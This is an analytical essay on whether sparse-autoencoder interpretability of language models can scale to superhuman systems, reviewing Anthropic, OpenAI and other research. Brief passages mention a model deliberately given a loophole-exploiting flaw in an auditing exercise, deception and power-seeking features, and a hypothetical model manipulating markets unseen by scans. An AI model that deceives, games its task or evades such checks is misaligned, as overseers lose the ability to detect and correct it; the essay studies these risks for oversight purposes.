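On 5 October 2023 Anthropic released the one-layer study by Bricken and colleagues with an announcement for general readers, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*. At the end, Anthropic wrote that, for the first time, it felt that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". The sentence before this shows that Anthropic was referring to taking the method from its small model to "frontier models which are many times larger and substantially more complicated", though out of context the remark could mean that the science of interpretability was finished. Frontier models then included GPT-4, which was already being sold, and the announcement does not discuss superhuman models.

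"Science" also had a narrow meaning here. The scientific obstacle had been that single neurons respond to unrelated things, which left researchers without a unit to study. Features gave them one, and a human rater who didn't know which were features and which were neurons scored the features as much more interpretable. Anthropic claimed that the next obstacle was of a different kind, and the word "next" leaves open that others could follow.

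The sentence was too confident even as a claim about size. When Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, they distinguished superficial limitations of their work, such as training the dictionary on the wrong mix of text, from "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research to address". One of these challenges was that features are spread across layers. They also doubted parts of the underlying theory, and thought it quite plausible that some concepts take up a surface of several dimensions rather than one direction, as the days of the week might lie around a circle. A month later, Anthropic's recruitment post described research and engineering as "inseparable". Because many research ideas fail, the team built heavy infrastructure only for those that had already worked on a small scale.

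In the Sonnet paper, Templeton and colleagues worried about "more fundamental differences in how large models operate". They were comparing large models with small ones, and described their own one-layer model as a particularly extreme example of a small one, but a reader could easily take the phrase to be about alien minds. A method that works on one layer could plausibly fail on many, for instance because a deep network stores its concepts differently. Templeton and colleagues tested that possibility on Sonnet, and the method worked. In May 2026 they reissued the paper with an abstract that gives the open question as "whether dictionary learning methods scale beyond small transformers". Transformers are the type of network that language models use. The abstract also keeps the earlier caution that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

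Commentators have made looser claims, mostly about model size. Three days after the 2023 announcement, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) that Anthropic appeared to have made a major breakthrough in the interpretability of large language models. Anthropic had studied a very small model. Ryzhenkov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, wrote that the Sonnet work "proves that SAEs are effective for deeper, multilayered networks". "Proves" is strong for a study of one layer in one model, but the claim is still about depth, not superhuman models.

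The Decoder's headline *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts* made a claim about GPT-4's concepts in general, but OpenAI had shown only that some of the patterns it found in one layer of GPT-4 match concepts people have. OpenAI had described its 16 million patterns as "oft-interpretable", and its *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) listed among the limitations that many were hard to interpret and that OpenAI had no good way to check its interpretations. The article below the headline reported these limitations accurately.

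### Statements about systems smarter than people

OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary is easy to mistake for a result on superhuman models because of who made it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control "AI systems much smarter than us", and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date (OpenAI, *Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Gao and colleagues worked on sparse autoencoders as that team's interpretability group, and the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, co-wrote the paper. Both left OpenAI in the month before the paper came out (Willison, *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, 2024).

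Gao and colleagues measured how error changes with the number of features and, because language models were likely to keep growing, "how sparse autoencoders scale as the subject models get larger". They neither made nor tested any claim about superhuman systems. But their team had a mandate for superhuman AI, so a reader could reasonably assume that the paper was about scaling towards it. OpenAI had used "scale" to refer to capability in 2023, when it warned that its existing ways of aligning models "will not scale to superintelligence", because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

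The plan also required less of interpretability than the team's mandate suggests. OpenAI wanted first to build a roughly human-level AI that could do alignment research, and then to use many copies of it to align more capable systems step by step. Automated interpretability was meant to help check that first system by searching it for "problematic internals". Researchers would have needed to interpret a model about as capable as themselves, and would have had machine help with the more capable systems that came later. Whether machines can give that help is a separate question from whether interpreting the first system is affordable.

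At the end of the GPT-4 announcement, OpenAI said it hoped that interpretability would "one day" increase trust in "powerful AI models by giving strong assurances about their behavior". It gave no date and no argument, and on the same page it estimated that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. This hope is hedged enough that it doesn't conflate results on larger models with results on superhuman ones.

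The statement that most deserves this criticism is by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he predicted that interpretability would become "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI", which he called an MRI for AI. He would "bet strongly" on this happening within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was that, by 2027, "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He didn't say which problems count or how often a method must catch them to be reliable, so it will be hard to tell whether the company has met the goal.

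The systems Amodei had in mind include superhuman or nearly superhuman ones. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how it worked. By his estimates, the interpretability "MRI" could come three to nine years after the first such systems. He recognized this gap, so he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence and argued for export controls on chips, which he thought could create a lead of one or two years.

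His confidence rests on recent progress in scaling to larger models and dictionaries. A year earlier, he wrote, nobody could identify millions of concepts in a model or trace its reasoning, and now they could. He acknowledged that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, where he expected millions, and he thought that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He also wrote that over 30 million concepts had been found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that is the size of the dictionary, and only about 12 million of its features were live. On his estimate of a billion concepts, the share found is about 1%, not 3%.

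What he doesn't discuss is whether the geniuses in the datacenter would think in concepts that people share.

### From "it ran on a larger model" to "it will work on a superhuman one"

To get from the published results to a superhuman system, an argument has to go roughly as follows.

1. Researchers found readable features in a one-layer model, and later in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.
2. So they will find readable features in still larger models. This assumes that they can keep a dictionary's coverage from shrinking as models grow, at a cost somebody will pay.
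3. A superhuman model will be a larger model of the same kind. This assumes that greater ability comes with greater size, and that the model still stores its concepts as directions, few of which are active at a time.
4. The dictionary will contain the features that make the model superhuman. This assumes that those features aren't concentrated in the part of the activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.
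5. People will be able to read those features. This assumes that the concepts are ones people have or could learn.
6. So people will understand the system well enough to judge whether it is safe. This assumes that its reasoning is short enough to follow and that any danger lies in the part they can read.

Step 1 is an observation. The engineering debate is about step 2, which has decent but incomplete support. The later steps need evidence that measurements of model size don't provide.

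The assumption in step 3 may not hold, because a model can become more capable through further training or longer chains of reasoning without becoming larger. Its skill might then lie in how it combines ordinary steps over thousands of tokens, which a dictionary that describes one token at a time wouldn't show directly. Gao and colleagues trained their dictionaries on passages of only 64 tokens, which they said might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

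Step 4 is doubtful because SAEs tend to miss features that rarely activate. A concept that a model needs only for the hardest problems in one field would rarely be active in ordinary text, so it might be among the last a dictionary captures.

At step 5, whether interpretability works on larger models becomes a separate question from whether it can reach superhuman concepts. The results so far still give some evidence on the second question. Claude 3 Sonnet was vastly more capable than the one-layer model, and if features had become steadily stranger with capability, researchers should have noticed by then. A small calculation shows how far this evidence goes. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities: features stay readable at every level of capability (steady), become less readable all the way up (declining), or stay readable up to about the level of the best people and then stop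 being readable (cliff). If the Sonnet result had a 90% chance of occurring under steady or cliff and a 30% chance under declining, then after the result steady and cliff each have a probability of about 43%, and declining has 14%.

So success on Sonnet should make someone more optimistic about superhuman models. But it raises the probabilities of steady and cliff equally, because they make the same predictions for every model below the level of the best people. Further successes of that kind could eliminate declining and still leave the other two at 50% each. The starting probabilities are made up, but steady and cliff would remain equally likely under any others that began with them equal. Only a different kind of evidence can distinguish them, either from systems that already surpass people at something or from arguments about what capable systems have to represent.

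Chris Olah's curve of how readable a model's concepts are at each level of capability is one argument of that second sort. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, a primer on Anthropic's circuit research, briefly makes another, drawing on the neuroscience of vision to argue that different intelligent systems sometimes represent what they perceive in similar ways. That may be true of vision, which human brains already do very well, but it gives less reason to expect convergence on tasks that people do badly. Amodei comes closest to the issue when he notes that AI models predict DNA and protein data in ways that are often hard for people to understand. He cites recent research as showing that interpretability can help people understand the patterns behind these predictions. That is a claim about conceptual reach, but he doesn't connect it to his forecast.

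The usual quality measures can't settle step 5 either. Suppose raters examine 100 random features and can make sense of 70. The other 30 might be badly learned, mix several concepts, or be machine concepts. The score is the same whether five of them are machine concepts or none are. A better dictionary that raises the score to 80 has fixed ten features, but the five could easily be among the 20 that remain. Gao and colleagues found that a large fraction of their features' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not clearly fit a single concept, and thought that better techniques and greater scale could potentially fix this. That is reasonable for GPT-4, where a flaw in the dictionary is the most likely explanation for an unreadable feature. For a superhuman model, it would mean treating the machine concepts one is looking for as noise to be removed.

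Some machine concepts would also be mistaken for familiar ones. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" scored well, because the score mostly rewarded catching the feature's activations and did little to penalize false alarms. They warn that this failure gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Their check for 61 known distinctions also "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". It can show that a familiar concept is missing from a dictionary, but not that an unfamiliar one is present.

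Amodei's argument has a gap at steps 4 and 5, but he has a partial defence. He wants to detect problems such as lying, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. These are human concepts, so a superhuman system trained largely on human writing would probably represent them too. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without understanding the patient's thoughts. Similarly, if interpretability only has to recognise familiar kinds of misbehaviour, much less of step 5 has to be true.

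Scanning a superhuman model for known problems still requires some understanding of its concepts. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for deception and power-seeking in Sonnet, warned that there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". A feature for lying is active when a model reads a spy novel, for example. To distinguish this from real deception, an investigator has to understand something of what the model is doing at the time, which may involve concepts the investigator lacks. The model could also cause a kind of harm that the scan doesn't cover. It could manipulate a market by a mechanism no regulator has thought of, without representing this as fraud, and the scan would find nothing wrong. It is therefore partly fair to accuse Amodei of conflating larger models with superhuman ones, because he extends a trend in size to systems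 of a different kind. The accusation is mostly unfair to the research papers, whose claims are limited to what they tested.

### The same mistake in reverse

Sceptics can make the opposite error, which also relies on hidden assumptions, by treating the compute needed to map a model's features as evidence that superhuman models are beyond human understanding. That compute depends on how many features there are and how rare they are, not on whether a person could understand them. Even if a full dictionary for Sonnet would take far more compute than training Sonnet did, and a frontier model needs trillions of features, those features could all be ordinary, each representing something like a minor footballer, a chemical compound or a line of an old instruction manual. Mapping them all would take an enormous amount of compute, but a person could understand any one of them.

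A small model can also have concepts that are strange to people. AlphaZero is tiny compared with GPT-4 and takes little compute to record and analyse, yet it used chess concepts that grandmasters had to study to learn. The large amount of compute needed to interpret a big model implies unreadable concepts only if the concepts the dictionary misses are strange as well as rare, and the scaling laws don't measure strangeness.

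The second version starts from poor results on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's SAE features did worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful intent, and some infer that SAEs have no chance with superhuman concepts. The result is a reason to distrust SAEs, but it isn't evidence that the concepts themselves are unreadable. The probe succeeded with a single direction, so the model represented this human concept in about the simplest possible form, and the SAE failed to isolate it. This slightly supports the optimists' view of what models contain. The DeepMind team drew a conclusion only about research priorities, which the evidence supports.

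The third version treats a worry about future models as a conclusion about current ones. Even if superhuman models someday reason mainly in alien concepts, interpretability could still be useful on current models, most of whose work plainly involves concepts that people share. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise is little evidence of how the tools would do against a superhuman system that was hiding something, but catching a similar flaw in a model before its developer releases it is valuable either way.

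## The case that capable models' concepts stay within human reach

Results on current models can't show whether concepts stop being readable at some level of capability above the best people. Anyone who expects to understand a superhuman model therefore needs some other reason for confidence. Chris Olah offered one in 2019, when he led an interpretability team at OpenAI. His forecast turns pessimistic past human level, but other optimists have tried to extend the case further.

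### Olah's curve

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote up Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah replied that the account was "pretty accurate". A graph in the post plots a model's interpretability against its strength.

The graph starts high because people can read very simple models directly. Linear regression, for example, predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, and each weight has an obvious meaning. The curve then falls. Olah thought this was because middling networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match. A small image classifier with no room for "dog" might use a mixture of fur, grass and a leash instead. Stronger networks have room for the real concept, so the curve rises again. Olah had found that InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, had clearer concepts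 than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012. He expected this trend to stop at about human level, as models moved to concepts that were "still crisp but now quite alien".

So even the optimist's curve turns down once models become superhuman. Hubinger concluded that interpretability should be useful up to artificial general intelligence, "though perhaps not for very far past" it. He still thought this would be valuable if AI improves gradually, because people would have time to use the tools while models are around human level. He also suspected that the downturn assumes people interpret models unaided, and that they might do better with AI help.

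A model can also be above human level in some areas and below it in others. The forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, which asks whether the curve fits language models, notes that GPT-3 was already superhuman in some respects. One model could be on the rising part of the curve for cooking and on the falling part for protein chemistry. If so, models that are weaker than people overall could already contain some alien concepts.

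### Concepts that take effort to learn

A commenter on Hubinger's post asked where the graph should place AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Olah had not examined the program and called his answer "wild speculation", but he thought it must have abstractions that human players neither have nor anticipate. He did not consider this unusual, because ordinary image classifiers had already taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort, and he expected the graph's downward slope to consist of abstractions that greatly help anyone who masters them but need "more and more effort to understand".

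On this reading, the first machine concepts past human level are ones people can learn, and the difficulty is the time it takes to learn them, which could still be too long. Suppose a specialist needs a week to learn one such concept. A thousand concepts would take about 20 years of one person's work, which a research field could easily manage. A million would take about 20,000 years of work, and the model might be obsolete before anyone had finished.

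Olah accepted that fully interpreting a network would produce a large volume of material. He compared it to turning the network back into readable code, which might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. No one person needs to know the whole kernel, because many people each understand a part and the connections between parts are documented. If a superhuman model's reasoning divided up in the same way, people could understand it collectively, but a single argument that draws on thousands of parts at once would be harder to divide among them.

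Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, in a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence is human-understandable, provided that the intelligence contains implicit explanations and belongs to "some explanatory complexity class". The weak version replaces "everything" with "most", which one could measure by the share of the model's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. Both versions assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, and memory aids and other tools for thinking.

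The idea behind the conjecture comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Similarly, there may be a class of minds that can each understand anything another mind in the class understands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask other researchers to formalise this idea and then prove or refute it.

The conjecture doesn't explain what an "explanatory complexity class" is. If people and superhuman models are in the same class, the principle implies that people can understand the models, but if the models are in a higher class, it implies nothing about whether people can. So the principle doesn't yet answer the question about superhuman models, which would require establishing whether they are in the same class as people.

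The analogy with computers also proves less than optimists need. A person with enough paper could simulate a language model perfectly by doing every multiplication by hand, without learning why it gave its answer. The weak version has a further problem for safety work, because an explanation that covers 95% of a model's behaviour could leave out the 5% that an investigator is looking for.

### Do stronger models get easier to read?

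Observation supports only the rising part of Olah's curve. In a later comment on the "Valley" post, Olah said he had made the graph for a talk in about 2017 as "a vague intuition", and that people should not take it too seriously. In image models, he had seen that a classifier of handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one. Larger networks that scan an image with small filters are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He described these observations as neither rigorous nor systematic.

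More systematic studies did not find this rise in interpretability. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine vision networks that differed in size, training data and training method, and found little to no difference in how interpretable their units were to people. Interpretability did not depend on a network's accuracy when the explanations were natural images that activated a unit, but it fell as accuracy rose when they were synthetic images generated to activate it. Networks whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives the same warning in its title about a newer generation of vision models.

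These studies count against the trend, but they measured individual units, which can be hard to read even if the model's concepts aren't strange. Olah suggested several reasons why interpretability might vary with model strength. Weak models may use confused concepts, as he first thought. They may also memorise details of their training data, which produces unhelpful features, or pack more features into each neuron through superposition. The pattern might also be a quirk of the vision models he studied. He suspected a mixture of these. If superposition explains much of the valley, the curve partly reflects how models store concepts and gives little guidance about which concepts a superhuman model would have.

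In an exchange that the "Valley" post reproduces, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that the valley exists in language models, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, which is "completely unlike images". The post's writer replied that current models might not have left the valley yet. On that view, a model like GPT-2 is too small to grasp that "cheese" and "fromage" mean the same thing, and a larger model would have a single, crisp concept for both. Another commenter found that a tiny network trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) was very clean. The commenter guessed that words and symbols suit tidy algorithms, while an image model has to use many of its weights to turn pixels into anything meaningful.

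In an early measurement of the trend in language models, Bills and colleagues reported in 2023 that their automated labelling method worked poorly on larger models, and suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. This may not contradict the rising part of the curve, because they were labelling neurons, so superposition may again be the cause. They also used a much stronger model to explain weaker ones, so their results are weak evidence about cases where the explained model is the stronger one.

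Sparse autoencoders should remove some of the superposition, and their features score higher. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared dictionaries of several sizes for Gemma 2 9B and found that the largest had the highest scores. Stronger language models also wrote better explanations, but the benefit levelled off, and explanations from Claude and the 70-billion-weight Llama scored about the same. So for the features tested, the labeller's ability was no longer the main limit. This would apply to a superhuman model only if its features resembled those of Gemma 2 9B.

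Another commenter on the "Valley" post suggested that the vertical axis show the total amount of capability people can interpret instead of the share. Someone who understands 30% of a model that can do a thousand things understands 300 of them, compared with nine for someone who understands 90% of a model that can do ten things. Progress in interpretability could therefore look impressive for years while the fraction people understand shrinks with each new model. The total may matter more for scientific discovery, but the share matters more for a safety check.

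### Daniel Filan's objection

Even if the rise is real and better image classifiers do have more human-looking concepts, Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year later, thought this was weak evidence that systems somewhat smarter than people would have understandable ones. He wrote that the classifiers appear to use concepts close to ours, but that it is hard to reason confidently about a concept without knowing how the network builds it. He also pointed out that when researchers search a wide enough range of images for the one that activates a neuron most strongly, the result often looks like nothing at all, which suggests that people do not really know what the neuron represents.

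Circuit tracing has since answered part of this objection, because researchers can now trace how some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku arise from earlier ones and test the links by suppressing features. The objection based on bizarre images is harder to answer. A feature that responds to dogs in every ordinary photograph, and also to patterns of coloured noise, matches the human concept only on the inputs people usually check. A superhuman model would be most useful on unusual inputs, where people would have the least reason to trust the familiar label.

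Filan also noted that people easily understand one another's concepts, yet neuroscientists can't recover those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. A model might likewise think entirely in human concepts that no available tool could extract. As a small example, Google DeepMind failed to isolate harmful intent with sparse autoencoders, though a simple probe could find it. Even if models' concepts stay human, researchers would still have to find them.

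### Why the world might fix the concepts

Optimists who want to go beyond Olah's curve need a reason for concepts to stay human above human level. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has proposed one called the natural abstraction hypothesis. It has three parts:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly all the information that matters at a distance.
2. A wide variety of minds and learning systems will end up using roughly the same summaries.
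3. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

A gas shows how the first part works. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a complete description would need six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. Collisions quickly scramble almost all of this detail. Someone on the other side of the room can predict nearly everything about the air that will affect them from its temperature, pressure and volume. A different kind of mind making the same predictions would have good reason to use the same few numbers, because the rest of the information never reaches it.

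Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expects AI systems to become more interpretable as they start to use human concepts, because he thinks the world itself largely determines which abstractions are useful. The usual example is trees, a recurring pattern on Earth that visiting aliens would also notice if they paid attention, so the concept does not depend on some peculiarity of the human mind.

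Betrayal is a harder case, because it depends on how human minds work, and an AI that never met people might not need the concept. Shah answers that early AI systems will have to deal with people, so they will need it too. This argument is plausible for concepts a system needs to predict what people do. It is less reassuring about a system's own plans, since a model can predict which actions people would call a betrayal without using that concept to choose its actions.

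There may also be many patterns as compact and useful as "tree" that people cannot conceive of, and people would not notice the gap. In a milder version of this, nobody had the concepts of entropy or inclusive genetic fitness for most of history, though the patterns they describe were always in the world. Students could learn both concepts once someone had worked them out. A strong learner with enough data would presumably have found entropy before people did.

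The argument that the world fixes the concepts implies that a superhuman model will share people's concepts where they have had plenty of data and strong reasons to get things right, as with trees, but will have natural concepts that people lack where they have had neither. In those latter fields, Wentworth's third part, that the summaries are the ones people already use, is an extra assumption. Even in physics, the gas example shows only that a good summary exists, not that a person could learn every such summary. It is encouraging that people learned the concept of entropy, but they know only of the concepts that somebody managed to learn.

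### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If the world determines models' concepts, different models should represent it more similarly as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this is happening. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. The hypothesis treats images and text as different shadows of one reality, and holds that networks trained on either converge towards the same statistical model of that reality.

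Huh and colleagues tested this by measuring whether two models treat the same inputs as similar. They took captioned images from Wikipedia, then found each caption's nearest neighbours according to a language model and each image's nearest neighbours according to a vision model. The alignment score is the proportion of neighbours the two lists share. Better language models aligned better with vision models, even though the two kinds were trained on different data. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than weak ones did. The paper also cites earlier work that found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same pattern in a range of vision models.

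"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three pressures that could cause models' representations to converge. A model that has to solve many tasks has fewer possible solutions than one that has to solve a few. Larger models are more likely to find the best solution if there is one. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, which rules out many complicated ways of fitting the same data.

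For one family of learning methods, they also derive what the endpoint would be. The methods train a network to recognise which observations tend to occur close together. Under idealised conditions, the similarity that the network learns for two observations a and b equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose lightning occurs in 1% of short periods, thunder in 1%, and both together in 0.8%. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.01% of periods. They coincide 80 times as often as that, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 80, or about 4.4. Thunder and toast, which are unrelated, have a PMI of zero. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the pictures occur together as often as the descriptions do. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on text should therefore learn the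 same similarities.

Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues ask how language could fully convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or how an image could express a belief in freedom of speech. In one test, alignment rose as captions became more detailed, as one would expect if missing information partly limited it. Huh and colleagues also warn that narrow systems, such as one that only predicts protein structures, might find shortcuts and not converge.

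The alignment Huh and colleagues measured between language and vision models reached only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On average, the two models shared between one and two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models compared on 1,024 items would score about 0.01 (10/1,023), so the agreement is well above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

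The larger difficulty is that the hypothesis predicts convergence on reality, which people's concepts only approximate. Convergence therefore moves models towards people in fields where that approximation is good, but where it is poor, models move closer to one another and away from people. Even then, if all strong models shared a machine concept, people would have to learn it only once.

### What the retests found

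Later studies found that some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two causes. Wide models, whose activations have many dimensions, score high on some similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated. Deep models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Since capable models tend to be both wide and deep, either effect could make models appear to converge as they become more capable.

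They corrected for this by shuffling the data. If a researcher randomly reassigns captions to images many times, any similarity that remains must be due to chance. They took the level τ that only 5% of such shuffles exceed and rescaled the observed score s:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

For example, a raw score of 0.5 looks substantial, but if shuffled data often reach 0.4, the corrected score is only 0.17. When the result is the best score over many pairs of layers, each shuffled score is also the best over those pairs.

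Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between alignment and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure that Huh and colleagues had used. More capable models are more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place items. Gröger and colleagues consider this a refinement of the original hypothesis, not a refutation.

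Wu and Khosla's *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared 16 language models by ranking the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model and correlating the rankings between models. The correlation averaged about 0.53 over all pairs. It was only about 0.10 among the nearest 0.5% of sentences, and rose to about 0.31 when the neighbourhood covered 20% of them. The models' representations were therefore much more similar in their broad layout than in their detail.

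Gröger and colleagues found that models agree more about neighbours as they become more capable, while Wu and Khosla found that this agreement is low compared with agreement about overall structure. Both can be true if models start with little agreement about neighbours and gain some as they improve. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that convergence is still not precisely defined, and that earlier comparisons of local and global structure changed what was being compared as well as the scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are converging to.

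The low agreement between models on detail weakens the case for human reach. Models that agree on the broad layout share distinctions any reader would make, such as between sentences about football and sentences about tax law. Expert concepts usually draw distinctions within a topic, and superhuman concepts presumably would too. Wu and Khosla found some agreement on finer distinctions. The correlations were 0.50 and 0.52 within sets of sentences that shared a meaning or a task, against 0.48 across a varied sample, but the correlation fell to 0.33 within sets that shared only their grammatical form. Changes to logical scope, such as turning "not all the guests left" into "all the guests did not leave", disrupted agreement more than changes to syntax or to who did what. People would recognise this shared sensitivity to logic.

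Convergence would be most useful to interpretability if it extended to individual features. However, *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) cites work showing that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn largely different features. The paper also compared a smaller and a larger dictionary of features from a model of molecules. The larger dictionary contained near-copies of over 80% of the smaller one's features in the first layer, but only 55–65% in deeper layers. If two dictionaries for the same model contain different features, it is hard to interpret differences between the features found in two models.

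### Likeness to people

Agreement among models brings their concepts within human reach only if the models also resemble people, which comparisons with brain activity test directly. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared nine language models with recordings of people listening to speech. The layers of the trained models processed language in an order similar to the brain's. Untrained versions showed no such match, so the similarity comes from learning and not from the architecture alone.

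More capable models also tend to match brains better. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found a correlation of 0.77 between language models' scores on an instruction-following test and how well their activations matched human brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that if brains share the representation that models converge towards under the Platonic hypothesis, whatever moves models towards it should also make them more brain-like.

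Some of this trend may again be an artifact. Gröger and colleagues point out that when researchers predict brain activity from a model's activations, having many dimensions can inflate the score of a model that isn't really brain-like. These experiments also use ordinary language, which people process effortlessly. They can't show whether a model processes a research problem the way a mathematician does, let alone whether a model much better than the mathematician would.

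### Human text and reinforcement learning

A simpler explanation for much of the likeness is that Wu and Khosla's models all learned mostly from human writing. To predict what people write, a model has to represent the distinctions that writers make, whether or not every mind would need them to understand the world. Wu and Khosla found that the models were less alike when the input was a list of words or grammatical sentences with invented words, and they suggest that the regularities of natural language support convergence. This finding fits the simpler explanation, but it also fits the idea that language reflects the world.

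Agreement between vision and language models is better evidence that the world shapes what models learn, because images aren't text. Huh and colleagues found that colours have a similar arrangement in human perception, in text and in how often they occur together in images. But images also carry human influence, because people chose what to photograph and cameras record three colour channels to match the three kinds of colour receptor in human eyes. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for systems that reason like people, so convergence on human-like representations may reflect those developers' choices even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

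Reinforcement learning weakens the link to human text because it adjusts a model according to whether its attempts succeed, not whether they resemble human writing. It rewards a concept that no writer has ever used if that concept helps the model solve hard problems, whereas predicting text gives little pressure to learn it. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to improve models at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so its effect on concepts is a central uncertainty for the optimistic case.

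There are reasons to expect the effect to be modest at first. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned from human text, so the model starts with human concepts and may only need to combine them better. The model also writes out much of its reasoning in words. And if Huh and colleagues are right that fewer solutions work as the number of tasks grows, training on a wide range of problems should push models towards general concepts rather than idiosyncratic ones.

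Training for a narrow goal might do the opposite, and Huh and colleagues report one small sign of this. CLIP, a vision model trained to match images to captions, aligned with language models better than other vision models did, but its alignment fell after further training to sort images into fixed categories. That further training was not reinforcement learning, though, and lower alignment need not mean stranger concepts.

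There is little direct evidence on systems that learn by acting. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have tested convergence for static images and text but hardly at all for models that predict the results of actions. The studies of convergence in language models compare them by size, family or skill at predicting text, not by how much reinforcement learning they have had. The clearest cases so far of systems that learn by acting are game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, and grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's concepts.

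Researchers could test this on language models by training a dictionary in the same way on copies of one model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning. They would look for new features that matter to the model's correct answers and that no label describes well. Anthropic's comparison of early and late versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a step toward this, but the changes it reported were in features people could already name, such as those for fake or suspicious content. To look for machine concepts, researchers would have to study the features without good labels and have specialists try to learn them. If the specialists succeeded, but took longer to learn later models' features, the result would match the slope that Olah described.

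## The case that superhuman models will use concepts people lack

The argument that the world determines a model's concepts is reassuring only where people's own concepts are already good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, finds very little reassurance in it. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, several of which concern interpretability.

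### What lies behind the numbers

In item 25, Yudkowsky makes an engineering complaint that nobody knows what is going on inside the huge arrays of numbers. In item 33, he goes further and writes that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use", so its thoughts would not translate well into human thinking even if people could see past the numbers. If he is right, people could not understand the entries in even a perfect dictionary of the AI's concepts.

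He gives little direct argument for item 33, but some of his other items support it. In one, he argues against the hope that learning from human writing will keep a model's concepts human. He says that writing records only the outer layer of human thought and that a model can't imitate what nobody wrote down, so a system that predicts people very well must have found its own way of working them out.

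Another argument concerns usefulness. People will want a superhuman system because it can make plans that they couldn't make, and such plans depend on things they don't know. Yudkowsky says that if people could foresee every effect of a system's plan, the system would be much weaker than people in that field. This is a good argument that overseers will lack facts but a weaker one that they will lack concepts, because a plan to cure a disease might depend on one unknown fact about a protein that any biochemist could understand once told.

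Yudkowsky applied item 33 to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as well as to future systems. The claim about GPT-3 has held up worst, because dictionaries for larger models contain many features that people recognise at once, though much of those models' activity remains unexplained.

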